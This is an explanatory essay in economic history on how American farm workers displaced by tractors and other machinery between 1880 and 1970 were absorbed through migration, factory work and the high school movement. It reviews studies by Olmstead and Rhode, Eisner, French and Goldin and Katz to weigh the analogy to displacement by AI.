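# How displaced US farm workers were absorbed: migration, manufacturing and the high school movement

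## When farm jobs declined and where the workers went

The share of American workers who were farmers or farm laborers fell from more than 40 percent in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970. Over that period, steam engines, tractors and harvesting machines took over most of the labor of growing food, tens of millions of people left farms, and jobs grew in factories, offices, shops and schools. Economists call this kind of shift structural change, and the American case is among the best documented.

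People now cite this history to argue that workers replaced by artificial intelligence will find other jobs, as farm workers did when machines ended the country's main occupation. Some credit the spread of high schools for making that transition smooth. Optimism about farm machinery already appeared in an October 1948 Fortune cover story, which the magazine later revisited (Fortune, 2025). Its unsigned author pointed out that in 1800 three in four workers had to farm, which left one in four for all other work. The economist David Deming draws a more cautious lesson in his newsletter essay *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, which points out that steam-powered machines capable of automating farm work existed for more than a century before the work was automated.

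Economists divide the reasons people left farming into push, meaning falling demand for farm labor, and pull, meaning better pay or prospects elsewhere. Displaced workers are those who needed new work because their farm work disappeared, which excludes someone who quit because a car plant paid better. Both push and pull reduce the farm share of employment, so its decline from 40 percent to 3 percent could reflect almost any mix of the two.

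### How many jobs disappeared

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) used census samples going back to 1880 to calculate the share of workers aged 18 to 64 in each occupation. Farming's share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade over the whole period. It dropped nearly 8 points between 1880 and 1900 and more than 13 points between 1940 and 1970.

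But their introduction puts agriculture at 40 percent of employment "at the dawn of the twentieth century". That is hard to reconcile with a series that starts a little above 40 percent in 1880 and then falls 8 points. The round number most likely comes from a different count. A count of workers of all ages would include the teenagers and old men left out of the 18-to-64 sample, and many of both worked on farms. Farm employment is also easily confused with farm population. *Amber Waves* (2005), a magazine of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), gives 39 percent for 1900, but that is the share of Americans living on farms. For the later years, *Structural Change out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2009) shows the employment share reaching 10 percent in 1955.

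| Year | Farm share of workers (percent) | Farm share of population (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | over 40 | |
| 1900 | low to mid 30s, by subtraction; 40 in the round figure | 39 |
| 1930 | | 25 |
| 1940 | 16 or 17, by subtraction | over 20 |
| 1945 | | 17 |
| 1955 | 10 | |
| 1970 | about 3 | 5 |

Shares can fall while the number of jobs holds steady, so the number of jobs matters too. The most useful evidence on it is indirect. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) estimated how much labor the tractor saved. They began with a USDA estimate that in 1944 tractors saved 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of caring for horses and mules, compared with 1917–21. They then made their own, deliberately low estimate for 1944 to 1959. They credited the tractor with three quarters of the time saved in preparing and cultivating the land and none of the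 time saved at harvest, because by then the effects of combines, corn pickers and cotton pickers could not be separated from those of the tractors that pulled or powered them.

By 1960, the total saving was 3.44 billion hours of labor a year. At 2,000 hours per worker, that equals 1.72 million workers, or 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. But farm workers typically worked 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year, and at that rate the saving equals roughly 2 million workers.

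If the saving of 1.72 million is 27.3 percent of the decline in farm jobs, the decline was about 6.3 million jobs. Olmstead and Rhode also put the saving at 24.3 percent of farm employment in 1960, which implies that about 7.1 million people still worked on farms that year, down from about 13.4 million in 1910. Farm employment therefore fell by roughly half in fifty years.

Some popular accounts say that nearly 10 million farm jobs disappeared in half a century, which overstates the loss from 1910 to 1960 by more than half. Counts of people do show declines that large. The census farm population fell by 9.9 million in the 1950s alone, though USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms* attributes 4.5 million of that to a change in the definition of a farm resident. Jones compared seven series on farm labor and concluded that none was sufficient alone for tracking people out of farming.

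Tractors also affected farm employment indirectly, by freeing land that had grown feed for horses and mules. Farm work animals consumed the crops from about 79 million acres in 1915, but horses and mules needed only 5 million by 1960. Farmers used the freed land for food, cotton and cattle, which, Olmstead and Rhode argue, almost surely lowered farm prices between the wars. Tractors could therefore cause a family to lose its living through lower prices, even if the family had never competed with one directly.

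### Leaving the land

Farm families had enough children that the farm population would have grown if nobody had left, as Banks, in *Farm Population Estimates for 1910-62*, pointed out. Migration did all the shrinking. Federal estimates of net movement off farms begin in 1920:

| Period | Net movement off farms, people per year | Percent of farm population per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–25 | 666,000 | 2.1 |
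| 1925–30 | 593,000 | 1.9 |
| 1930–35 | 58,000 | 0.2 |
| 1935–40 | 708,000 | 2.3 |
| 1940–45 | 1,602,000 | 5.8 |
| 1945–50 | 677,000 | 2.8 |
| 1950–55 | 1,115,000 | 5.4 |
| 1955–60 | 910,000 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 794,000 | 5.7 |
| 1965–70 | 594,000 | 5.5 |

The wartime peak includes men who entered the armed forces, because from 1940 the estimates count them as leaving the farm population when they joined and as returning when they came home. The figures also include families who stayed in the same house after the land around it stopped being a farm. Between 1940 and 1970, the net outflow totaled about 28 million people, from a farm population of 30.5 million in 1940. Births replaced some of them, so the farm population fell by only about 21 million. After 1950, the yearly outflow gradually fell because the farm population was shrinking, but the rate at which people left did not fall.

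Many of these migrants were young adults or children, so 28 million departures do not mean anything like 28 million lost jobs.

The farm population fell fastest in the South, where more than half of all farm residents still lived in 1950. In the 1960s the southern farm population dropped from 7.2 million to 3.8 million, with 7.3 percent leaving each year, compared with 3.8 percent in the Midwest. This was in large part because cotton growers mechanized and largely gave up sharecropping, in which a family worked a landowner's plot for part of the harvest. Both Black and white families had made their living as sharecroppers, but Black families left at a much higher rate, and the Black farm population fell by about five-eighths during the decade.

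### Which jobs grew

Deming and colleagues find that the jobs that replaced farming in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were spread evenly across many occupations. They measure what they call churn by adding up the absolute changes in every occupation group's share of employment over a period. Churn was higher from 1940 to 1970 than in any other period since 1880, and much higher than in the computer age. Construction, installation and repair work grew quickly in those years, as did professional and office-support jobs. Transportation shrank along with farming, falling from 15 percent of employment to 8 percent as cars and trucks displaced the railroads.

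As farming's share of employment fell, the data suggest that the gains went, on net, to jobs outside blue-collar work. Blue-collar work, which covers factories, construction, transport, repair and general manual labor, employed about 40 percent of workers in 1880 and about the same in 1960, though it added millions of jobs because the labor force was growing. Professional jobs, including teachers, engineers and managers, went from under 10 percent of employment in 1880 to about 45 percent in 2024, with the fastest growth coming after most of the farm exodus was over.

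Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke instead treat manufacturing as the place farm workers went. They cite research by Buera and Kaboski in which the service share of the labor force started rising only after farming had dropped below 5 percent of output. Classification probably explains part of the disagreement, though perhaps not all of it. A bookkeeper at a steel mill, for example, is an office worker by occupation but a manufacturing worker by industry.

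We also can't tell from the shares who took the new jobs. European immigrants filled many of them in the early decades, and women entered clerical work in large numbers in the 1950s and 1960s. An office job that opened in Chicago in 1955 helped a displaced cotton picker only if he or someone in his family could get it.

A county-level study, *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (Eisner 2019), comes closer to connecting the jobs lost with the jobs gained. Tractors suited some crops much better than others, so a county's crop mix helps predict how heavily its farmers would adopt them, for reasons that have little to do with how its factories were doing. For each farm resident whom tractors could have affected as of 1910, 0.4 residents had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940. Manufacturing employment grew by 0.2 jobs for each such resident.

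This works out to two jobs for every four or five people who left, but it doesn't show what share of them local factories absorbed. The ratio makes the shortfall look too large, because "residents" includes children and others who were not looking for work. It may also make the shortfall look too small, because the 0.2 counts jobs, and some of the people who filled them may never have lived on a farm. The safest conclusion is that factory work expanded where tractors pushed people out, and that factories were only one of the places they went.

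### Telling push from pull

When farm technology improves, fewer farmers can feed everyone, because people want only so much food however cheap it gets (economists know this as Engel's law). The other farmers have to find something else to do. When factories improve, they can pay more, and workers leave farms for the higher wage. In both cases, farm employment falls and wages rise on farms and in factories. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke built a model with both forces and found that the price of manufactured goods relative to farm goods can distinguish them. This relative price rises when better farming makes food cheaper and falls when better factories make manufactured goods cheaper.

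In growth rates, their result is

p̂ = Â − M̂ + (a positive term)

where p̂ is growth in the relative price of manufactures, Â is growth in farm productivity and M̂ is growth in productivity everywhere else. The extra term comes from labor moving between the sectors when each additional worker adds less than the last. Because it is positive, the test is lopsided. A falling relative price can only mean that pull was stronger. A rising one is ambiguous unless the rise is large, since the price would creep up even if both sectors improved at the same speed.

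In the United States, the relative price of manufactures fell steadily until 1918, fluctuated until the end of the Second World War, and then rose. Direct estimates also show that productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster outside farming than on farms from 1820 to 1948. After that, farm productivity grew faster, at 1.7 percent a year against 1.4 percent outside farming. So the pull of nonfarm productivity growth was the stronger force moving workers off farms before the First World War, and the push of farm productivity growth was stronger after the Second. *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke 2011), the published version of the study, found a similar pattern across 12 industrialized countries, with pull stronger until 1920 and push stronger after 1960.

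The decline as a whole is an imperfect precedent for displacement, because much of the fall in farming's share before 1920 reflected people leaving for something better. The later decades, when the annual outflow was also at its largest, look more like a technology shock to workers. The model also assumes that labor moves freely and everyone works, so each person who leaves a farm has a job waiting. The method can apportion the causes of the decline, but it can't show that departing workers found other jobs, because it assumes they did.

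The debate over whether machines pushed workers off farms or better wages drew them away has been most heated over cotton picking after 1949. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, remembered the arrival of the machines as "the time we was told to leave the farm." But planters in the Mississippi Delta insisted in 1954 that machines had displaced nobody. Peterson and Kislev's estimate, for years the leading statistical one, favored the planters' side. It attributed 79 percent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere and 21 percent to cheaper machines.

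Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, found that real pay for picking cotton fell by 31 percent between 1949 and 1964. If factory wages had been drawing workers away, growers should have had to pay more to keep them. Grove and Heinicke rebuilt the data for 12 cotton states, adding costs that earlier work had left out, such as transporting and housing pickers, and modeled the supply of pickers and the demand for them separately. In their preferred version of the model, cheaper machines explain 47 percent of the decline in hand picking and higher nonfarm wages only 4 percent. The Soil Bank, a federal program, also contributed. In the years when it paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton, hand picking shrank at more than one and a half times its average pace.

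The result is less certain than the main estimates make it look. When Grove and Heinicke adopted Peterson and Kislev's assumption that crop yields affect only the supply of pickers, pull again accounted for more than machines, 26 percent against 10. In some other versions of their model, higher factory wages appear to *increase* hand picking, which makes no sense and probably reflects how closely wages and yields moved together. Peterson and Kislev's period starts in 1930 and so includes the wartime labor shortage, when pull was strong. But the evidence of falling pay does not depend on the model and is hard to explain away. On balance, the case for push in the 1950s looks stronger.

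The study measured cotton picked by hand and did not track what happened to the pickers afterwards. Some moved north, while others stayed in places that are still among the poorest in rural America. The federal government subsidized the research that mechanized the crop, but proposals to pay for relocation or retraining failed.

### The 1930s

During the Great Depression, from 1931 to 1933, more people moved onto farms than off them. The farm population rose by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, enough to offset its decline in the 1920s.

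In *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, Boone and Wilse-Samson traced the moves of 9.3 million men by matching them across the 1930 and 1940 censuses. Men from places that depended on durable goods manufacturing, which the slump hit hardest, were more likely to end up on a farm by 1935. A growing share of those who moved to farms lived in the state where they were born, which suggests that many had gone home to relatives. Farms offered these men housing and a vegetable garden, rather than good jobs, at a time when there was little public relief.

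Meanwhile, mechanized farms were still shedding workers. To isolate the effect of machinery, Boone and Wilse-Samson compared hilly counties with flat ones, since tractors do badly on slopes. Counties with an average slope 10 percentage points steeper had farm populations about 5 percent larger by 1935, after adjusting for their farm population in 1930. Farm residents in flat counties were more likely to leave their county, but no more likely to leave farming. Many moved to poorer land and farmed to feed themselves.

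The evidence is imperfect, because perhaps a fifth of the matches between censuses are wrong and hilly counties differ from flat ones in more than tractor use. But two other results make the finding hard to dismiss. The 1935 farm census included a separate question about people arriving from towns, and the answers show the same pattern. And in the 1920s, when tractors were spreading fast but towns were hiring, steepness had no such link to population growth.

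A displaced farm worker in 1932 could have lost his livelihood and still be counted as a farmer, so the employment figures for those years overstate how well the economy was doing. Net movement off farms did not return to its 1920s level until the second half of the 1930s. It then more than doubled in the early 1940s, when war plants and the armed forces were both taking people on.

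## Which generation left farming

An occupation can shrink without anyone in it changing jobs if older workers retire and fewer young people replace them. Economists call people already working in an occupation when a technology arrives "incumbents" and people who start work afterwards "entrants". A farmer's son who went straight from school to a steel mill was an entrant. He may have preferred the mill or found no opening on a farm, but he did not lose a job.

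An invented example shows how to separate the two routes. Suppose a workforce has four cohorts of equal size. (A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, followed as they age.)

| Cohort | Percent farming at the start | Percent farming ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 46 | retired |
| Second oldest | 42 | 37 |
| Third oldest | 38 | 32 |
| Youngest | 34 | 25 |
| Entrants | not yet working | 26 |
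| Average of those at work | 40 | 30 |

Half of the 10-point fall in the farm share comes from people leaving farming and half from fewer people joining. The three cohorts still at work reduce their farm shares by 5, 6 and 9 points, and since each makes up a quarter of the workforce, this lowers the average by 5 points. The other 5 points come from replacement, because 46 percent of the retiring cohort farmed and only 26 percent of the entrants do. Any displaced workers are among those who left farming, along with others who left for better pay.

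### How much of the decline came from new cohorts

Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, made a calculation of this kind for much of the world. From censuses and labor surveys, they worked out what share of men aged 25 to 59 farmed, by year of birth. Their core sample has 52 countries, with an average of 27 years between the first and last survey. For each country they fitted the equation

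log(farm share of cohort c in year t) = Yₜ + C꜀ + error

where Y captures whatever moves all cohorts out of farming at the same time, such as falling demand for farm labor, and C captures lasting differences between people born at different times.

On average, the farm share fell by 2.1 percent a year, and new cohorts accounted for 56 percent of the fall. But older workers find it harder to switch, and this simple version of the method counts some of their immobility as a difference between generations. Adjusting for age reduces the new cohorts' contribution to 38 percent. The "nearly half" in the paper's summary lies between these two estimates.

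The method attributes less of the decline to entrants than the arithmetic in the example does. Applied to the invented numbers without the age adjustment, it would attribute about 30 percent to them instead of half. This is because the conditions driving incumbents out also keep some entrants from farming, and the equation counts that effect under Y.

The pattern also differs a great deal between countries. In Brazil, most of the decline came from people leaving farming during their working lives. In Indonesia, the share of each cohort working in farming hardly changed as the cohort aged, and farming shrank because a smaller share of each new cohort farmed.

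A global average therefore doesn't show what happened in the United States. The closest figure in the main results is an average for nine high-income countries, including the United States, Canada, France and Greece. New cohorts account for 59 percent of the decline in those countries, with or without the age adjustment. But these estimates cover 1960 to 2010, and most of the American decline came earlier. By 1960, farming employed less than a tenth of American workers.

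Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, studied moves between all sectors in 47 countries and also found that new cohorts accounted for more than half of the change. Among people who switched sectors during their working lives, half of the switching happened by age 30 and most of it by 40, which implies that workers over 30 made less than a quarter of the total shift. A farm worker who lost his place at 45 and looked for work in another sector was therefore attempting a move that few people his age made.

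### How much schooling explains

Porzio and colleagues think cohorts differed mainly in human capital, the skills and knowledge people acquire at school and elsewhere, which tend to pay better outside farming. In their data, a cohort with an extra year of schooling on average has about 10 percent less farm employment, relative to the country's trend.

To test whether schooling was the cause, they collected 33 school reforms and 77 political events, such as wars and independence, that could have changed how much schooling children got. In Mozambique, schooling stagnated during the war of independence from 1964 to 1975, and the children affected were more likely to farm as adults than the trend would predict. The same pattern appears across the whole sample. However, the reforms predict schooling only weakly (the usual test statistic is below 3, and economists generally want at least 10), so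 the size of the effect is uncertain.

They then used a model to estimate how much of the decline in farming came from rising human capital. If prices stayed fixed, the estimate would be about 40 percent. But when fewer people are willing to farm, food becomes more expensive and farm pay rises, which keeps some workers on the land. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to about 20 percent.

Even that figure overstates the separate contribution of schools. Porzio and colleagues estimate that about half of the growth in human capital was a response to the shift out of farming, as people acquired skills for the jobs that were growing. On that estimate, the remaining growth in human capital explains roughly a tenth of the decline.

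### What happened to the adults

Economists match people across censuses to learn what became of individual farm workers, which cohort averages don't show. Boone and Wilse-Samson did this for the 1930s. Two doctoral dissertations use linked census records to compare farm workers in counties that mechanized quickly with those in counties that mechanized slowly.

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed men in ten Midwestern states from 1910 to 1930 and 1940. As in her earlier county study, she used the crop mix to predict where farmers would adopt tractors, because the first mass-produced models worked well for wheat and hay but sat too low to pass over growing corn. She mainly compared farm workers with other workers in the same county, measuring how the gap between them changed with the number of tractors.

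French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, followed about 277,000 farmers and farm workers across most of the country from 1910 to 1920. Like Boone and Wilse-Samson, he used the ruggedness of the land to predict where farms would mechanize. He measured mechanization by the growth in the value of farm equipment per acre.

The two reach different conclusions about adults. Eisner found that many stopped working. For each additional tractor per 100 acres of farmland, men who had worked in farming in 1910 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a job in 1930 and 19 points more likely to be out of the labor force. But one tractor per 100 acres is an unrealistically large difference. By her estimates, a county planted entirely with small grains would have had only about a quarter of a tractor more per 100 acres than a county with no small grains, which implies a difference in employment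 of about 4 points.

By 1940 the effect on employment had shrunk to about 4 points per tractor, or 1 to 2 points between the extremes. Some of the men who left the labor force may have retired, since a farm worker who was 45 in 1910 was 65 by 1930. The census doesn't show whether they could have found work if they had wanted it.

French found no effect of mechanization on employment, but some men changed occupation. Hired farm workers were 10 percentage points more likely to leave farming in counties that mechanized one standard deviation faster, roughly the gap between an average county and one in the top sixth. About half of all hired workers left farming during the decade anyway. For farmers and the relatives who worked for them, the effect was only 2 or 3 percentage points and could easily have been zero.

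The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 19 points. It also leaves most departures unexplained. French calculates that mechanization accounts for at most 9 percent of moves out of farming between 1910 and 1920, which fits the evidence that opportunities elsewhere mattered more than displacement in those years.

Hired workers who left farming in fast-mechanizing counties took jobs that paid about 10 percent less than the jobs other leavers found. Leaving farming still usually led to better-paid work. Leavers' occupations paid $1,046 a year on average, compared with $777 for all hired workers, including those who stayed. Most of the 10 percent gap disappears when French values each occupation at its national pay instead of its local pay. The likeliest explanation is that displaced men stayed nearby and crowded into the same local jobs, which held down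 wages there.

The evidence for this pay result is much weaker than that for hired workers leaving farming. The result is not statistically significant at conventional levels. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so French had to estimate pay in 1920 from what the same jobs paid in 1940. Hired workers in fast-mechanizing counties show no loss of pay when he includes those who stayed in farming.

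Both studies could be right about adults, because they cover different periods and places. French's study ends in 1920, only three years after mass-produced tractors became available, and Eisner's counts hired hands and farm owners together. But French's result deserves more weight. Eisner repeated her analysis for 1900 to 1910, before tractors could have had any effect, and found that employment was already changing differently in the counties that would later adopt them. The three crops she used to predict tractor adoption should also produce the same result, but in most cases they do not.

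French's checks came out better. Rugged counties were no less productive than others in 1900, after he adjusted for soil and climate, but had fallen behind by 1920. Ruggedness also had no detectable effect on whether people outside farming changed jobs, which it would have had if it reflected a general difference between local economies.

### What happened to their children

Eisner found that boys under 18 who lived on a farm in 1910 were more likely to be farming in 1940 if their county had more tractors, contrary to the familiar story that machines sent farm children to town. Compared with other boys in the county, their likelihood of farming rose by 33 percentage points for each additional tractor per 100 acres. The difference would be about 13 points between a county with no small grains and one that grew nothing else. Farm boys in counties with more tractors were also less likely to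 have attended high school or to have left their home county.

She concludes that entrants could learn the skills that mechanized farming required, while incumbents struggled to adapt. Another possibility is that tractors made the family farm more worth inheriting.

This seems to conflict with her county study, in which tractors reduced the number of people on farms. Where tractors spread, boys who did not grow up on farms became less likely to take up farm work by 1930, which may explain part of the difference. The number of people in farming could then have fallen because fewer outsiders entered, while farmers' own sons stayed.

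French traced sons who were 12 or younger in 1910 to the 1940 census and found no clear effect of mechanization on whether they farmed, which directly conflicts with Eisner. The two also disagree about schooling. French's estimates suggest that farmers' sons got about half a year more schooling in fast-mechanizing counties, though with a large margin of error. The studies differ in region, dates and measure of mechanization. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, but neither study shows which does.

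Eisner and French disagree about earnings partly because of differences in definition. Eisner found that farm boys in tractor counties had lower wages but were more likely to have other income. Many of them became farmers, who live mainly on profits. French compared only sons who worked outside farming, and found that farmers' sons earned about 17 percent more if their fathers' county had mechanized one standard deviation faster.

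The sons of men who had left farming by 1920 earned about 24 percent less if their fathers had left a faster-mechanizing county, which suggests that some of the losses passed to the next generation. But the estimate is imprecise, and men who left such counties may have differed from other leavers in ways that also affected their sons. When French groups the sons by their fathers' jobs in 1910, the sons of hired workers show no loss. The evidence for the gain among farmers' sons is stronger.

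French also estimates, by simulating the lives of 30,000 workers with and without the new machinery, that mechanization left 16 percent of workers worse off over their lifetimes. Their combined losses equal 11 percent of the total gains, and about a fifth of those losses fall on children. However, the model does not fit the period closely. In the census, older farm laborers earned much more than young ones, while in the model they earn almost the same. The estimate is therefore more useful for showing that a technology can help most people and still hurt a sizable minority than for counting the people it hurt.

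### Why neither study finds extra migration

Neither Eisner nor French found that mechanization made adult farm workers more likely to move away, even though millions of people left farms in these decades. The studies compare counties with many tractors to counties with few, so they don't capture migration that was equally common in both. If 30 percent of farm workers had left their home county for city jobs in both kinds of county, the comparison would show no effect on migration.

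Comparing rugged counties with flat ones leaves out the national effect of city wages, which could attract workers from both. It also leaves out any migration that machines caused by lowering crop prices, because lower prices affected farmers everywhere. The comparison measures only the additional movement caused by having more machines nearby, and there seems to have been little of this among adults before 1940.

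The samples also miss many of the people who moved. Both studies follow only men, and both end before the 1940s and 1950s, when the largest departures took place. Eisner leaves out the South. French includes it, but Black men made up 16 percent of the farm workers eligible for his study and only 9 percent of those he could link between censuses. The evidence is therefore thinnest for Black families in the South, who later left farming at an especially high rate.

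## The high school movement and the move out of farming

Much of the move out of farming may have happened as children took up different work from their parents, and a popular explanation is that high school prepared them for it. Tim Knowles, who heads the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, makes this case in the Fortune article *AI is about to disrupt millions of jobs* (Knowles, 2026), drawing on the economist Byron Auguste. By Knowles's account, farming fell from a third of employment to 8 percent in 50 years. Policymakers, employers and parents realized that the new jobs needed different preparation, and states passed compulsory education laws. The number of high schools then grew by an average of one a day for 30 years, until the United States had a higher percentage of high school graduates than any other country.

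The strongest version of the argument is that farm jobs disappeared, the country built schools in response, and the graduates filled office and factory jobs their parents could not have done. This would explain how the economy absorbed displaced workers only if the loss of farm work caused much of the schooling and the people who lost that work got the schooling. The evidence for both is weak, although schools probably helped many farm children get better jobs.

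### How schooling grew and what it paid

The high school movement was the spread of free public secondary schooling from about 1910 to 1940. Over those years, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds enrolled rose from 18 to 71 percent, and the share of young people graduating rose from 9 to 51 percent (Goldin and Katz 2011, *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*).

High schools began to spread well before the enrollment boom. In *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity*, Doxey, Karger and Nencka (2026) compiled a national record of high schools and estimate that the number of places with one rose from about 730 in 1850 to nearly 9,700 in 1900.

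The value of a high school education in those years is hard to measure because no federal census before 1940 asked about both schooling and earnings, but Iowa's 1915 state census did. Goldin and Katz (1999) used a sample of its index cards in *Human Capital and Social Capital* and found that each year of high school went with about 12 percent higher earnings for men aged 18 to 34 outside farming. The figure was 10 percent for men of all ages and 12.5 percent for unmarried women aged 18 to 34. At 12 percent a year, four years of high school would mean roughly 60 percent higher pay.

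A companion paper, *Education and Income in the Early 20th Century* (Goldin and Katz, 1999), attributes about half of the extra pay for men to getting into better-paid occupations and the rest to higher pay within occupations. Iowa had little advanced industry, but blue-collar workers there with some high school were more likely to be machinists or electricians and less likely to be laborers. Goldin and Katz's best guess is that employers valued people who could read manuals and blueprints and do algebra.

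A high school education raised earnings in farming as well as outside it. Among men in farming, each of the first four years of high school was associated with earnings more than 11 percent higher. Some of this could reflect inheritance, since sons of richer farmers may have received both more schooling and more land. Goldin and Katz therefore also compared Iowa's 99 counties. Counties where the share of adults with any high school or college education was 4.3 percentage points higher had crops worth 5.6 percent more per farm, after adjusting for land, machinery and soil.

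These figures compare people who did and did not attend, so they may overstate what school itself added. Adjusting for church membership and parents' origins made almost no difference, but the census did not measure ability.

### How a family decided

Goldin and Katz describe a family's choice with a simple rule. Divide a young person's life into two periods. In the first, he can either work or go to high school, and in the second he works. He should attend if

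(E₂/w₂ − 1)/(1 + r) > (C + w₁)/w₂

where

- w₁ is what he could earn in the first period by working instead of attending school
- w₂ is what he would earn in the second period without high school
- E₂ is what he would earn in the second period with it
- C is the direct cost of attending, such as books and transportation
- r is the discount rate, which is higher the more the family needs money now rather than later.

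If we multiply both sides by w₂, the rule is that the later gain in pay, E₂ − w₂, discounted by 1 + r, must be larger than the direct cost plus the lost wages.

Suppose that w₁ is $1,000, w₂ is $10,000, E₂ is $12,000, C is $100 and r is 0.5. The left side of the rule is 0.2/1.5, or about 0.133, and the right side is 0.11, so he attends. Then a factory opens nearby and raises w₁ to $1,400, without changing what adults earn. The right side rises to 0.15, and he takes the job. In dollars:

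| Situation | Later gain, discounted | Cost now | Attends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factory, r = 0.5 | $1,333 | $1,100 | Yes |
| Factory, r = 0.5 | $1,333 | $1,500 | No |
| Factory, r = 0.25 | $1,600 | $1,500 | Yes |

The last row shows a richer family, which can more easily wait for the money. The rule therefore predicts more schooling in wealthy places and less in places with good jobs for teenagers. Under this rule, losing a farm job affects schooling only by changing what a teenager can earn, how badly his family needs the money and what jobs he can get as an adult.

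### The race between education and technology

Goldin and Katz's 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*, is the work that people most often connect with the popular claim. But the race in its title concerns the education premium, the extra pay of workers with more schooling over those with less. Technology increases the demand for educated workers and schools increase the supply, an idea that Goldin and Katz take from the economist Jan Tinbergen. Economists usually write it as

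log(wₛ/wᵤ) = (1/σ) × [D − log(S/U)]

where S and U are the numbers of more and less educated workers, wₛ and wᵤ are their wages, and D is an index of the relative demand for educated workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can use one group in place of the other.

If σ is 2 and the ratio of educated to less educated workers doubles while demand stays the same, their relative wage falls by about 29 percent. If D rises by log 2 at the same time, the relative wage does not change.

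Demand for high school graduates grew quickly in the early twentieth century, as clerical workers rose from 4.8 percent of the nonfarm workforce in 1900 to 11 percent in 1920. But the supply of graduates grew faster. Doxey and colleagues cite Goldin's estimate that the high school premium fell by 37 log points between the 1890s and 1939, a drop of about 31 percent in the relative wage. In Iowa, the return to a year of high school for men outside farming fell by about 4 percentage points between 1915 and 1960.

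The equation does suggest one way that high schools could have helped displaced adults who never attended them. A farm girl who became a typist was not competing for a cannery job, and less competition for such jobs would have raised their relative pay. But the equation compares the wages of people who have jobs, so it can't show whether a farmhand who lost his job found another.

### Why some places built schools first

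Some of the early leaders in the high school movement were prosperous farm states. This suggests that the loss of farm jobs did not cause the movement; if it had, high schools should have spread fastest where farming was in trouble. Iowa, which ranked second in the country in taxable wealth per person in 1912, was at the center of what Goldin and Katz call the "education belt". By 1928 the belt ran from the Pacific states to Indiana, and New England had another cluster of leading states.

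Comparing the 48 states, Goldin and Katz found that graduation rates were higher where people were wealthier and lower where a larger share worked in manufacturing. Both results fit the family's rule, though the manufacturing estimate is imprecise. Factory jobs absorbed some displaced farm workers but also gave teenagers a reason to skip high school.

The movement was strongest in the small towns that served farmers and weaker on the farms themselves. Outside the South in 1910, 48 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds in villages of under 1,000 people attended school and had no job, compared with only 21 percent in cities of half a million or more. The figure for the open countryside was 36 percent, but that probably overstates high school attendance there, because one day's attendance counted and many older children were still in one-room elementary schools. In rural Iowa, farmers' children were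 roughly 30 percentage points less likely to attend high school than the children of white-collar workers.

The high school movement was a local effort rather than a national program. In 1932 the country had almost 130,000 school districts, and in 1925 state and federal governments together paid only 16 percent of the cost of schools. Local taxpayers had to agree to educate other people's children. Goldin and Katz see this as a loan between generations, in which older residents paid for the young, who later paid for the next generation. They think it was easier to arrange in places with a lot of social capital, meaning relationships that help a community get things done. Where wealth was very unequal, rich families could use private schools and poor families needed their children's wages, so both had reason to vote against a public high school.

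Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Graduation rates were higher in states with more residents over 65 and in states where more people owned cars, a sign of a large middle class. But Goldin and Katz acknowledge that small towns may also have led because teenagers there had little else to do. In their comparison of Iowa counties, the number of church congregations per person explained only a little of the small towns' lead in the share of young people who had ever attended high school.

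Many promoters of rural high schools wanted to keep families from leaving. Parents were moving to town, or boarding their children there, so the children could continue their education. A state report from 1911–12 recommended building schools in the countryside "to stop the drift of the population to the cities." Officials also told landlords that a good school would help them sell a farm. But the farm journal *Wallace's Farmer* warned in 1913 that children at town schools were "acquiring ideas that take them ultimately away from the farm." Goldin and Katz suggest that most farm parents knew only one child could take over the farm, and saw education as the best thing they could give the others.

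### What compulsory schooling laws did

Knowles gives compulsory education laws a central role, but few of them required anyone to attend high school. Under a typical state law in the 1920s, a 14-year-old who had finished six years of school could leave if he had a job. Between 1925 and 1934, only two states had laws strict enough to force young people into secondary school. Many of the rules on work permits also exempted children who worked in agriculture, so the laws were weakest for the children whose parents' jobs were disappearing.

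Goldin and Katz measured the effect of the laws by comparing how enrollment changed between 1910 and 1938 in states that tightened them and states that did not. The laws explain 3.4 points of a 50.4-point rise in enrollment, or 6 to 7 percent of it. In a separate calculation from the 1960 census, the laws account for about 6 percent of the growth in total years of schooling.

Even this estimate may be too high, because states may have tightened their laws when schooling was already growing for other reasons. It may also be too low, because Goldin and Katz had no good measure of how strictly states enforced the laws, and their comparison would miss any effect common to all states. By the same method, the spread of car ownership, their rough measure of rising prosperity, accounts for about 21 points.

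Compulsory schooling laws can matter more where schools are scarce. When Britain raised its school-leaving age from 14 to 15 in 1947, the share of children leaving at 14 fell from 57 percent in 1945 to under 10 percent in 1948. The law required the government to provide school places that had not existed. In the United States, most of the students whom such laws could have affected could already attend a free high school.

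### The South and the wartime farm boom

The South had the fewest graduates throughout the movement. After adjusting for wealth and other differences, Goldin and Katz found that graduation rates in southern states were about 4 percentage points lower than elsewhere in 1910 and 9 points lower in 1928. Segregation was only part of the reason, since white southerners also graduated at a lower rate than the country as a whole. The farm population later fell fastest in the South, so many of the people who left farming in the peak decades of the 1940s and 1950s came from the region with the fewest high school graduates.

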